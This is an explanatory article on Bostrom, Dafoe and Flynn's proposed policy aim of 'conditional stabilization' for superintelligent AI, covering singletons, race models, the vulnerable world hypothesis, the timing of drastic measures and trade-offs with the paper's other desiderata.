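# Conditional stabilization: Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's proposal on averting catastrophic coordination failure

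## What conditional stabilization means

Conditional stabilization is a proposed aim for public policy on superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities in general. If the world is heading for a catastrophic failure of global coordination that only drastic measures could avert, the aim is for someone to take those measures in time. They might include setting up a single world authority, monitoring the whole globe intensively, or strictly suppressing dangerous knowledge. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) propose this aim as one of twelve desiderata, or properties that they think deserve more weight in policy for superintelligent AI than in ordinary policy.

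Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Carrick Flynn, a research manager, worked on the paper with him there. The institute's *Annual Review 2016* dates their first working paper, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, to December of that year. In its abstract, they write that superintelligence could plausibly arrive "in the coming decades or century". Bostrom was using the phrase "conditional stabilization" by January 2017, when he listed it as a "desired property" on a slide in *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (Bostrom 2017). A substantial revision of the paper followed in 2018, and Oxford University Press published it in 2020 as a chapter of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by S. Matthew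 Liao.

The authors do not argue that superintelligence is coming. They assume that it arrives this century and ask what would follow for policy. In their scenario cheap machines can replace almost all human labour, research included. Early systems may quickly build better ones, and economic growth speeds up, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. Readers who find this incredible are free to treat the analysis as an intellectual exercise. The philosopher John Symons more or less does so. Symons (2025), in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Liao's volume, doubts the forecast but compares the scenario to the state of nature in early modern political philosophy, a kind of fable that helps people to organize their thinking. (Symons describes the chapter's starting point as the "imminent" arrival of superintelligence, which is a stronger assumption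 than arrival at some time this century.)

### The main terms

The paper uses "superintelligence" to mean something general. Bostrom's 2014 definition, quoted in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), likewise covers only intellects that far exceed human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify under either definition.

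A global coordination failure is an outcome that is bad for nearly everyone and that happens because states, firms or individuals cannot bind themselves to act together. It can happen even if nobody wants it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives an example, using a model in which two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and playing safe. In the "Trust" version of the model, both states would rather pause together than race. But a state that pauses while its rival races gets the "sucker's payoff", so without some assurance that the other will pause, each may race.

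A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or power large enough for its holder to dominate the world. Bostrom and colleagues mention such an advantage twice, once as something an actor could use, if necessary, to stabilize the world, and once as a way the first developer of superintelligence might come to determine the whole future alone.

Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, if nothing else were powerful enough to thwart the machine's plans. Such a machine might enforce only a few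 background conditions, and most people might hardly notice it from day to day.

A singleton does not need a government. Bostrom imagines a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people or states follow the code and can check who else does, holdouts do better by joining, and the code may spread until everyone follows it. If it is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, it counts as a singleton. World government is therefore one of many types of singleton, though a government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies were within reach. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, but Bostrom writes that they "could be good, bad, or neutral".

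### The vector field method

People disagree about how much equality, liberty or security matters. Bostrom and colleagues leave these disagreements open and ask in which direction the special circumstances of superintelligence should move a policy, whatever position it starts from. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical object that assigns an arrow to every point of a space. Here the points are political and moral positions, and the arrows are changes in emphasis. They say they mean the comparison metaphorically or qualitatively.

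In Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's schema, *X* is the emphasis that someone thinks states should give to some objective today, and *Y* is a set of special circumstances that would hold in a world with superintelligence. They claim that, in circumstances *Y*, the same person should give the objective an emphasis of *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*).

Their example is economic equality. In the simplest case *f* adds a fixed amount:

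*f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) = *X* + *c*

As an invented example, suppose a libertarian gives equality a weight of 1, a socialist gives it a weight of 8, and *c* is 2. In the new circumstances, their weights should be 3 and 10. Both have a reason to give equality more weight, though they remain as far apart as before. The function can also be more complicated. Perhaps everyone should think of equality differently, because some kinds of inequality stop mattering and others matter more.

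This depends on *f* having a pattern. If superintelligence had a different and unrelated implication for each ideology, *f* would be only a lookup table, with one entry for libertarians, another for socialists, and no rule connecting them. Analysts would have no general direction to report, and would have to go back to defending one set of values or working through the various sets one at a time. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a set of reader's notes, presents the point as being that facts matter separately from values. A commenter replied, it seems rightly, that facts must matter in a *shared* way, since two people may both care about the facts and still have no common reason to change course.

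In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues exclude from their list any advice that nobody wants everybody to follow. If new circumstances gave *A* more reason to harm *B*, and *B* more reason to harm *A*, the list would still leave out "put greater emphasis on attacking each other." Conditional stabilization would fail this test if it were stated as "Make sure that *we* can dominate the world if we have to." A version that doesn't name the actor has a better chance of passing, although agreement on it may not last once people ask who the actor is.

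The method implies that if superintelligence makes catastrophic coordination failures more likely, people should give more weight to the world's ability to take drastic collective measures, however much weight they give it now. The method doesn't determine how much more, or whether the new weight exceeds the weight they give to liberty.

### The wording

The desideratum takes up two sentences, and they make different claims.

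The first desideratum opens with "the development trajectory and the wider political context". These are features of the world as a whole, so it assigns no duty to any particular government or company. A policy does well on this desideratum if it makes a world that meets it more likely.

The condition is that "catastrophic global coordination failure would result in the absence of drastic stabilizing measures". This requires more than great danger. The danger has to come from a failure to coordinate; the separate problem of making an AI system behave as its builders intend falls under another desideratum. Milder measures also have to be insufficient, since if an ordinary treaty could prevent the catastrophe, it would not result from the absence of drastic measures. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn do not define "catastrophic". Their examples range from the destruction of humanity to a global economy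 in which competition wears away protections for artificial minds.

If the condition holds, "the requisite stabilization is undertaken in time to avert catastrophe". "Requisite" presumably means as much as is needed to avert the catastrophe and no more. How much that is remains an open research question. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes the question of the minimum intervention in other countries needed to keep the world stable, and gives AI-enabled surveillance as an example of such intervention.

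So the first sentence is about an outcome: stabilization happens, and happens soon enough. The second is about means, and the authors hedge it. The outcome "might mean that there needs to be a feasible option", open to "some actor or actors", to do one of three things:

- establish a singleton;
- institute a regime of intensive global surveillance;
- strictly suppress the spread of dangerous technology or scientific knowledge.

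The three can overlap. A singleton could run the surveillance, but so could a group of sovereign states acting by agreement. The list also doesn't look exhaustive. A footnote elsewhere in the paper describes stabilization in milder terms, as something that may involve centralizing control of the one dangerous technology, or a monitoring regime that detects and intercepts attempts to use it for destruction. This is still a lot of power, but monitoring aimed at one kind of act is narrower than "intensive global surveillance" suggests.

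Readers can easily conflate the two sentences. The reader's notes summarize the whole desideratum as "the ability to establish a singleton" or one of the other regimes, should the need arise. This is the option reading, which makes the aim a standby capacity, a means of stabilization that somebody builds in advance and holds back until the condition is met. The outcome reading stays closer to the first sentence. It still requires some option to exist by the time of the emergency, because stabilizing the world requires the ability to do so. The definition does not settle whether that option must exist years earlier.

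### Four test cases

On the outcome reading, the desideratum is an ordinary if–then statement, *C* → *S*, where *C* is "without drastic measures, catastrophic coordination failure would result" and *S* is "the requisite stabilization happens in time". It is false only when *C* is true and *S* is false.

If no such danger ever arises in a world, *C* is false, so that world satisfies the desideratum even if it has no means of stabilization. This may seem too easy, and the paper's wording (the trajectory and context "are such that" if the one, then the other) also allows a more demanding interpretation, under which a lucky but unprepared world might fail. Similarly, a theatre without exits harms nobody if it never catches fire, but people would not get out if it did. The demanding interpretation is probably more useful for judging a policy beforehand, without knowing whether the danger will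 come.

Suppose the danger arises and some actor has a workable way to avert it, but nobody acts, perhaps because the actor hesitates, misreads the evidence, or cannot get the decision through its own institutions. Then *C* is true and *S* is false, so the world fails the desideratum. It would pass on the option reading, because the actor had the ability to avert the danger. This is the clearest reason to prefer the outcome reading, since having that ability does not avert the danger if nobody uses it.

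In the third case, somebody sets up a singleton that isn't needed. *C* is false again, so the desideratum is satisfied. This is awkward, because the word "conditional" suggests restraint. But Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wrote "if" rather than "only if", so the desideratum doesn't limit stabilization when *C* is false. On the demanding interpretation, an unnecessary singleton might even score well, since it would be ready to deal with whatever problems arise. Objections to it have to rest on other grounds, such as the paper's separate desideratum against needless concentration of wealth and power, or the dangers of a bad singleton.

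Finally, suppose that governments with no plan and no prior machinery improvise a treaty and it works. If the treaty is drastic (say it bans a whole technology and lets inspectors in everywhere), then *C* and *S* are both true and the world passes. If a mild treaty is enough, then drastic measures were never necessary, so *C* was false and the world still passes. The world had no standby capacity in either case, so anyone who thinks it must build that capacity in advance also has to assume that improvisation would probably come too late.

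### World government and pauses on AI

Conditional stabilization differs from a call for world government, though the two are sometimes hard to tell apart. It applies only under a condition, a singleton is one of three options under it, and a singleton need not be a government. In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues recommend that scholars and philanthropists invest more in understanding "possibilities for world government". Bostrom has also predicted that Earth-originating intelligent life will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. The same essay lists both advantages and disadvantages of singletons.

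Conditional stabilization also differs from a pause on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting the race to superintelligence, on the grounds that the racers are stuck in a collective action problem and that a halt would need "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments". That proposal concerns one technology and assumes the danger is already serious enough to act on. Conditional stabilization covers any technology that could bring about a catastrophic coordination failure, including weapons that superintelligent AI might help invent, and it contains no claim that the danger is already here.

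Conditional stabilization can still mean supporting a halt. Someone who believes that the race will end in catastrophe unless governments stop it by drastic means believes that the condition already holds, so for that person the desideratum supports a halt. Someone who thinks the race is manageable can accept the same desideratum and oppose a halt, because the two disagree about whether *C* is true, which is a factual question. Being able to halt is also different from halting. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that work on the main safety problems could take years, even decades, and that developers who are already racing would struggle to stop for that long. A government that took this seriously might work on the means of stopping, such as ways to verify that rivals had stopped too, while its own companies went on developing AI.

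## Why drastic measures might be needed, and prepared in advance

The argument for conditional stabilization has three premises:

1. Superintelligence makes catastrophic coordination failures more plausible than they are in ordinary times.
2. Only drastic measures could stop some of these failures.
3. Nobody could improvise those measures after the danger became clear.

If all three premises are true, people have a reason to prepare the measures in advance. In the 2018 paper, Bostrom and colleagues argue mainly for the first, about plausibility. They say little about drastic measures, except that containing a cheap doomsday device could require "extreme and novel forms" of agreement and surveillance. On timing, they remark only, in a passage about turbulence, that well-considered norms and institutions typically take years or decades to create. The fuller arguments for premises 2 and 3 are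 in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), an earlier version of which they cite.

### Three routes to coordination failure

Bostrom and colleagues claim that catastrophic coordination failures "seem comparatively plausible" in a world with superintelligence. They give no probability, but describe three ways such failures could happen.

Drastic measures might be needed if superintelligent systems discovered a doomsday device, such as a biological or nanotechnological weapon that is cheap and easy to build once invented. Another danger is a race to superintelligence in which developers spend less on safety research, refuse delays for testing, and avoid control methods that use a lot of computing power or make their systems perform worse. More general "races to the bottom" could also occur, in which places with strict rules lose business to places with lax ones. For example, a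 country that protects digital workers from mistreatment might lose business to countries that don't, even if most countries would prefer that everyone protected them.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn cite a model of the race from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which covers any number of teams. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each rival, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. When *e* = 1, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

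Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1 both start at *s* = 0.8, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is bigger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety. The other team reasons in the same way, and both keep lowering their safety until *s* = 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

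The chance of disaster is now 50 percent. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 at total safety. Both teams are worse off, even though each chose sensibly given what the other was doing.

With *µ* = 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
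| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

Knowing how close rivals are makes the race more dangerous here, because a leader who sees one close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This weakens the hope that openness between rivals will calm a race, although Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder trust.

These percentages depend on simplifications, such as the assumption that adding one unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit, so they aren't forecasts. In the bottom row, halving the enmity removes the danger completely if nobody knows anyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which are fairly ordinary remedies. The model supports the claim that races are dangerous, but it doesn't show that stopping them takes drastic measures.

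Newer models reach different conclusions about how far fear of disaster slows a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if a catastrophe would hurt all the players equally, the harm cancels out of their calculations, so even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result by modeling two firms that would both lose all future profits in a disaster. When the hazard from moving faster than safety allows is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and when the hazard is high, only restraint is. The results are compatible because the first concerns how bad a disaster would be and the second concerns how likely speed makes it.

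The thresholds can be high, though. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game between developers who always play safe and developers who never do. Unsafe play is the only equilibrium until its risk of wiping out the developer's own winnings reaches about 51 percent. Between about 51 and 92 percent, everyone playing safe and everyone playing unsafe are both stable, so assurance that the others will play safe might be enough to make a developer play safe too.

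### Are small groups becoming more dangerous?

The doomsday device would require that destructive power spread to many people. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post replying to Bostrom's draft, doubts that this is happening. He had "yet to see anyone show a data series displaying such a trend", despite warnings that guns, germs, planes and computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more harm. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapon lethality. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

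Recent trials of AI help in biology have had mixed results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices attempted the main laboratory steps for producing a virus from genetic material. Of the 77 with access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, 4 succeeded, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. But on computer-based biology tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent.

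The laboratory result may already be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Bad advice as well as a lack of hands-on skill held the novices back, so better models remove part of the obstacle.

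Even if Hanson is right about the past, a flat trend is only modestly reassuring, because one invention could end it, and Bostrom and colleagues consider a world where machines do most of the inventing. His doubt also doesn't apply to races between states or companies, which don't depend on lone killers.

Hanson's other worry is harder to answer. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", and he thinks the same may be true of policy built around unlikely, extreme scenarios. Some of these scenarios are reasons for more governance and others for less, and they are very hard to weigh against each other. Superintelligence might make a doomsday device more likely, which would favor more governance, but it might also make a permanent tyranny more likely, which would favor less. Bostrom and colleagues themselves mention that automated surveillance could let a regime survive without public support.

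In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether competition over AI will become a race that neglects safety. They point out that companies in meatpacking, mining, steamboats and aviation competed by neglecting safety until regulators made them bear the costs of accidents. They also see no straightforward reason for countries to race, because careless deployment mostly harms the country that allows it. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but had no similar race for nuclear power, they note.

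They explicitly leave out military AI, which is a large exclusion when the question is whether great powers will race. They also consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, while Bostrom and colleagues assume that superintelligence will arrive. If it does, an accident might not stay local, and no regulator has authority over all the competing states in the way a national regulator has authority over its country's mining companies.

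### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that makes the "devastation of civilization" extremely likely, unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even in serious ways. There is no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems. And people have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic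 residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 percent lasting over a decade. As a share of population, 15 percent is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu, but far from extinction. Bostrom chose this threshold because he thinks even harm on this scale could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

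Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Suppose instead that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard could have asked other physicists to keep quiet, but he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. If millions of people were able to destroy a city, at least a few hundred would probably do it.

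Ease and destructiveness trade off. If a nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities might survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions, civilization probably wouldn't last more than a few years. Bostrom calls this kind of danger Type-1 and distinguishes it from three others:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can bring it about | "Easy nukes" |
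| 2a | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have incentives to do it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
| 2b | Very many actors each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up to devastation | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and people set it off by accident | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter |

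The doomsday device in the 2018 paper is a Type-1 danger. Bostrom classes a reckless race to superintelligence as Type-2a, and the erosion of protections for digital workers looks closest to Type-2b. He defines Type-0 as bad luck rather than coordination failure, because even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead. Even if the result is terrible, conditional stabilization therefore doesn't apply to Type-0.

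### Why milder measures might fall short

Bostrom thinks that stopping technological development altogether is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He sees more sense in slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This could give us more time, but it doesn't solve the problem if defence stays much harder than attack.

Making people kinder does little against Type-1 dangers. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many it would take to cause a catastrophe. For example, if the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across five orders of magnitude on a logarithmic scale, halving the number of would-be destroyers changes the outcome in only about 6 percent of cases. Kindness could help more in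 a Type-2a case, where a few governments hold the dangerous power.

Restricting materials works if they are rare, but not if they are as common as glass and batteries. Punishment doesn't deter people who don't mind dying. Bostrom calls censorship of dangerous information "at best a stopgap measure", since other people can rediscover it. This seems hard to reconcile with the 2018 paper, which lists strict suppression of dangerous knowledge as one of the three options for stabilizing the world. Suppression may be enough for some dangers or for a time, but by Bostrom's own account it is by far the weakest of the three.

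That leaves two measures. What Bostrom calls preventive policing would require states to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing mass destruction. Global governance would have to be strong enough to make states cooperate even when their vital interests are at stake. Type-1 dangers mainly require policing, while Type-2a dangers require governance, because a government that sees everything inside its own borders may still want to strike first. A pathogen that could kill billions might require both, since one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

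The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks Bostrom gave up too quickly on finding out what is in the urn. He proposes a map of possible technologies and their connections, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Such a map could be compact. A car has tens of thousands of parts, but a good mechanic only needs to know how groups of parts work together and which tend to fail.

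The obvious difficulty is complexity. Ćirković answers that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible (Orville Wright said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris) and puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. But he admits that these examples don't show that the problem is solvable. He also concedes that the map could be part of the additional risk assessment Bostrom suggests.

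Bostrom's reply to risk assessment also applies to mapping possible black balls, which lowers the risk only if it leads to some other measure. Knowing that a technology is a black ball doesn't stop a rival from developing it, and in the "easy nukes" case the map itself would be dangerous. The map may be useful mainly for giving people more warning, which would weaken the case for preparing drastic measures years ahead.

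Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. Their measures include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against known threats. They reject attempts to confine powerful AI to a few actors because the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian. Confinement would also leave everyone depending on a few systems that might fail. They think the best defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism are the same as those against any bioterrorism, such as controlling access to dangerous materials.

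Resilience seems to be enough for many dangers, and in those cases the condition in conditional stabilization isn't met. But resilience works only if enough survives the shock to recover, so it is a less convincing answer to a weapon that kills billions in one use, or that hundreds of people can use repeatedly. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that some of their measures, including the open release of AI models, might make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Premise 2 requires only that mild measures fail in some cases. Bostrom makes such cases easy to imagine, though he doesn't show how likely they are.

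### The timing argument

Bostrom doubts that governments would manage to build the surveillance or the global institutions in time if they waited for a black ball to appear. Someone could accept the argument so far and still prefer to wait, because governments would avoid the drawbacks of these measures if no black ball appeared.

Bostrom's main historical evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and giving up most of their weapons would have made them much safer and saved trillions of dollars. Yet they built up arsenals that peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Perhaps a greater danger would have forced an agreement, but Bostrom calls this "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". He adds that a worse technology could also give states stronger reasons to refuse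 or cheat.

The same record can be read more optimistically. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only nine states have them, partly because of treaties. How much this proves depends on how lucky the world was. Bostrom cites an estimate that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war, but he also cites scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the probability of war was always very low. If they are right, deterrence and modest treaties were enough to manage a very dangerous technology without drastic stabilization.

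Bostrom argues that states may not be able to coordinate quickly enough to avert a catastrophe. They need time to explain why they want an agreement, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions. One country can hold out for years, and by the time it joins, another may have changed its mind. But the warning could be very short. For example, a laboratory might publish a paper, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use the result for mass murder. Bostrom thinks the lead time could be "as short as hours or days", while a reliable system of intensive surveillance would take many years to build. The warning could even come too late if people deny the danger or if explaining it would spread the dangerous knowledge.

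Shocks have sometimes produced international agreements quickly because people had already done years of work. Bostrom mentions the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, as a success in contrast to the poor record on climate change. States signed it in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, but chemists had been warning about the problem since 1974. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, after talks that had begun in 1958.

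A response that took months or a couple of years would be fast enough for a danger that builds gradually, like greenhouse gas emissions. A race to superintelligence might also give years of warning, though the participants may disagree about whether a race is under way. Even some Type-1 dangers might leave time to respond after the first attacks, since Bostrom expects that the ruin of a few cities would create strong public support for extreme measures. Premise 3 is therefore most convincing for dangers in which the first disaster is already too large or the next ones follow within days.

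A country that already dominated the world could act faster than equally powerful countries negotiating with each other, but Bostrom points out that such a world would already have a weak or latent form of global governance. Where no country dominates, he suggests a standby capacity for surveillance and interception, which states would at first use far less than they could.

### A reason to prepare

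Bostrom concludes that these considerations give a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

The case for preparing in advance also depends on the other steps. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 30 percent chance that a catastrophic coordination failure will threaten, a 30 percent chance that only drastic measures would then stop it, and a 50 percent chance that improvised measures would come too late. Preparation would avert the catastrophe in at most 4.5 percent of possible futures, and in fewer if the prepared measures might fail. That is still a lot when the loss would be a large part of humanity. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for such numbers, since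 there are no similar past events and no precise model. They recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind those policies turn out to be wrong.

Some preparation passes that test. Bostrom suggests starting with better tracking of materials and equipment in biology laboratories, background checks on staff, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. In the 2018 paper, he and his colleagues urge policymakers to work harder on existing global coordination problems, partly as practice for larger ones. These steps would be useful even if no black ball ever appeared. A worldwide surveillance system on standby is much harder to justify in this way, because people would bear its burdens and risks whether or not the emergency came. Bostrom grants that even a system on standby may make oppression more likely. He thinks the risk might be worth accepting, but in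 the 2019 article he does not judge the overall balance of the arguments.

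## The paper's other aims and the policies that might meet them

Conditional stabilization is one of twelve desiderata, which Bostrom and colleagues arrange in four groups:

| Group | Desiderata |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress; AI safety; conditional stabilization; non-turbulence |
| Allocation | Universal benefit; epsilon-magnanimity; continuity |
| Population | Mind crime prevention; population policy |
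| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; adaptability |

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn write that a strong proposal would "accommodate each of these desiderata to a high degree". They don't rank the twelve, so anyone who applies the list has to decide what to do when two conflict.

### Aims that help and aims that conflict

The aim of speed and decisiveness helps most directly, because governments that decide too slowly will act too late. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggest that governments may need to be able to change constitutions quickly and to impose global arrangements much faster than states now negotiate and ratify treaties.

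Wisdom matters because somebody has to judge whether the condition for drastic measures holds, and a mistake could create a singleton that nobody needed or allow a catastrophe. The paper defines wisdom as "the ability to reliably get the most important things at least approximately right". Technical understanding is part of the same desideratum. The evidence for an emergency might be a technical claim about a weapon that nobody has built yet, and leaders who can't follow the argument would have to choose between conflicting experts without being able to assess their advice.

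Population policy could itself require stabilization. If a digital mind copied itself once a day, and every copy did the same, there would be more than a billion of them after 30 days. Average income could fall to bare subsistence. Countries might compete by relaxing limits on copying, just as they might by relaxing protections for digital workers. According to a footnote in the paper, avoiding this outcome would take global coordination, at least in the economy Robin Hanson modeled.

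Expeditious progress is harder to reconcile with stabilization. The aim has two parts: humanity should eventually develop safe superintelligence and use it well, and the benefits should come soon enough for people alive now to enjoy them. Stabilization protects the eventual benefits, since a ruined civilization would probably never get them. But suppressing research or halting AI could delay medical advances until they came too late for many people.

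Non-turbulence is a reason both to avert a catastrophic coordination failure and to avoid suddenly creating a world authority, since either would be extremely turbulent. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that existing agreements might weaken in turbulent conditions, which is a reason to test institutions while events are still fairly calm.

The aim of continuity is an orderly, stable path that keeps "concentration and permutation from being unnecessarily large". Concentration means that wealth or influence becomes more unequal. In the extreme case, one person owns and controls everything. Permutation is a change in who is rich and powerful.

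The authors think most people are cautious about power. Most would rather be sure of controlling their own life than accept a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none, although the expected number is one in both cases. Since nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, most people have a reason to agree beforehand that power should stay widely spread.

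### Making one actor dominant

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn mention two ways to prepare for coordination failures. Governments and others could gradually improve global institutions and strengthen norms of cooperation. Or they could prefer development paths that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use, "if necessary, to stabilize the world".

But the authors also cite the first developer having such an advantage as an example of how power could become far more concentrated. So a path that serves conditional stabilization this way works directly against continuity.

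They can partly reply that the definition of continuity includes the word "unnecessarily", and concentration that the world needs to survive isn't unnecessary. But the actor must have the advantage before anyone knows whether the world will need it. In the invented example in the previous section, preparation averted a catastrophe in at most 4.5 percent of possible futures. If preparing means making one actor dominant, that actor is also dominant in the other 95.5 percent or more.

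A similar problem arises with epsilon-magnanimity, the desideratum that values which take very few resources to satisfy, such as basic welfare for everyone, should get at least a tiny share of a vastly richer world's resources. In a footnote, the authors say this could happen because many actors each have some influence, or because one extremely powerful actor is generous. If power is concentrated in one actor who isn't generous, nobody else can make up for it.

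Speed and decisiveness includes an alternative that avoids much of this conflict. If governments can't decide quickly, it is enough that they have "a capacity to moderate the pace of developments" so that slower institutions can cope. Let *T* be the time that governments need to decide and act, and *W* the time between the first clear warning and the catastrophe. Stabilization comes in time only if

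*T* ≤ *W*

A dominant actor makes *T* smaller. Slowing AI development makes *W* larger, so a group of states might act in time without any of them dominating the others. For example, suppose that states need three years to agree on controls and a dangerous technology is two years away. If they can halve the pace of development, they have four years.

Slowing down delays the benefits of AI, and it requires some coordination to begin with, because a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. It also can't help against a weapon that somebody has already invented. Still, when the danger comes from AI development itself, slowing down seems the better option, since it doesn't require the world to trust a single actor.

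### Openness and the leader's margin

In his January 2017 slides, Bostrom discusses a related trade-off about openness, meaning how freely AI developers share things like their science, source code and training data. The more they share, the smaller the gap between the leading developer and its nearest follower. He guesses that the leader would be a couple of years ahead with little openness and a few months ahead with a lot. With maximal openness, the gap would be zero.

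A small gap makes it harder for one group to monopolize the benefits. But Bostrom goes on to list three suppositions and connects them with the word "doom", presumably because a leader without a margin couldn't deal with any of them:

- safety requires significant extra work after the AI is complete;
- operating the AI safely makes it perform significantly worse at first;
- the vulnerable world hypothesis is true in the world after the transition to advanced AI.

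If the extra safety work takes six months, a leader that is two years ahead can finish it and still be 18 months ahead, but one that is only three months ahead has to skip half the work or let a less careful rival overtake it.

A performance penalty has a similar effect. If safe operation halves the leader's rate of progress while a careless follower continues at full speed, the follower gains half a month every month. It would close a 24-month gap in four years and a three-month gap in six months.

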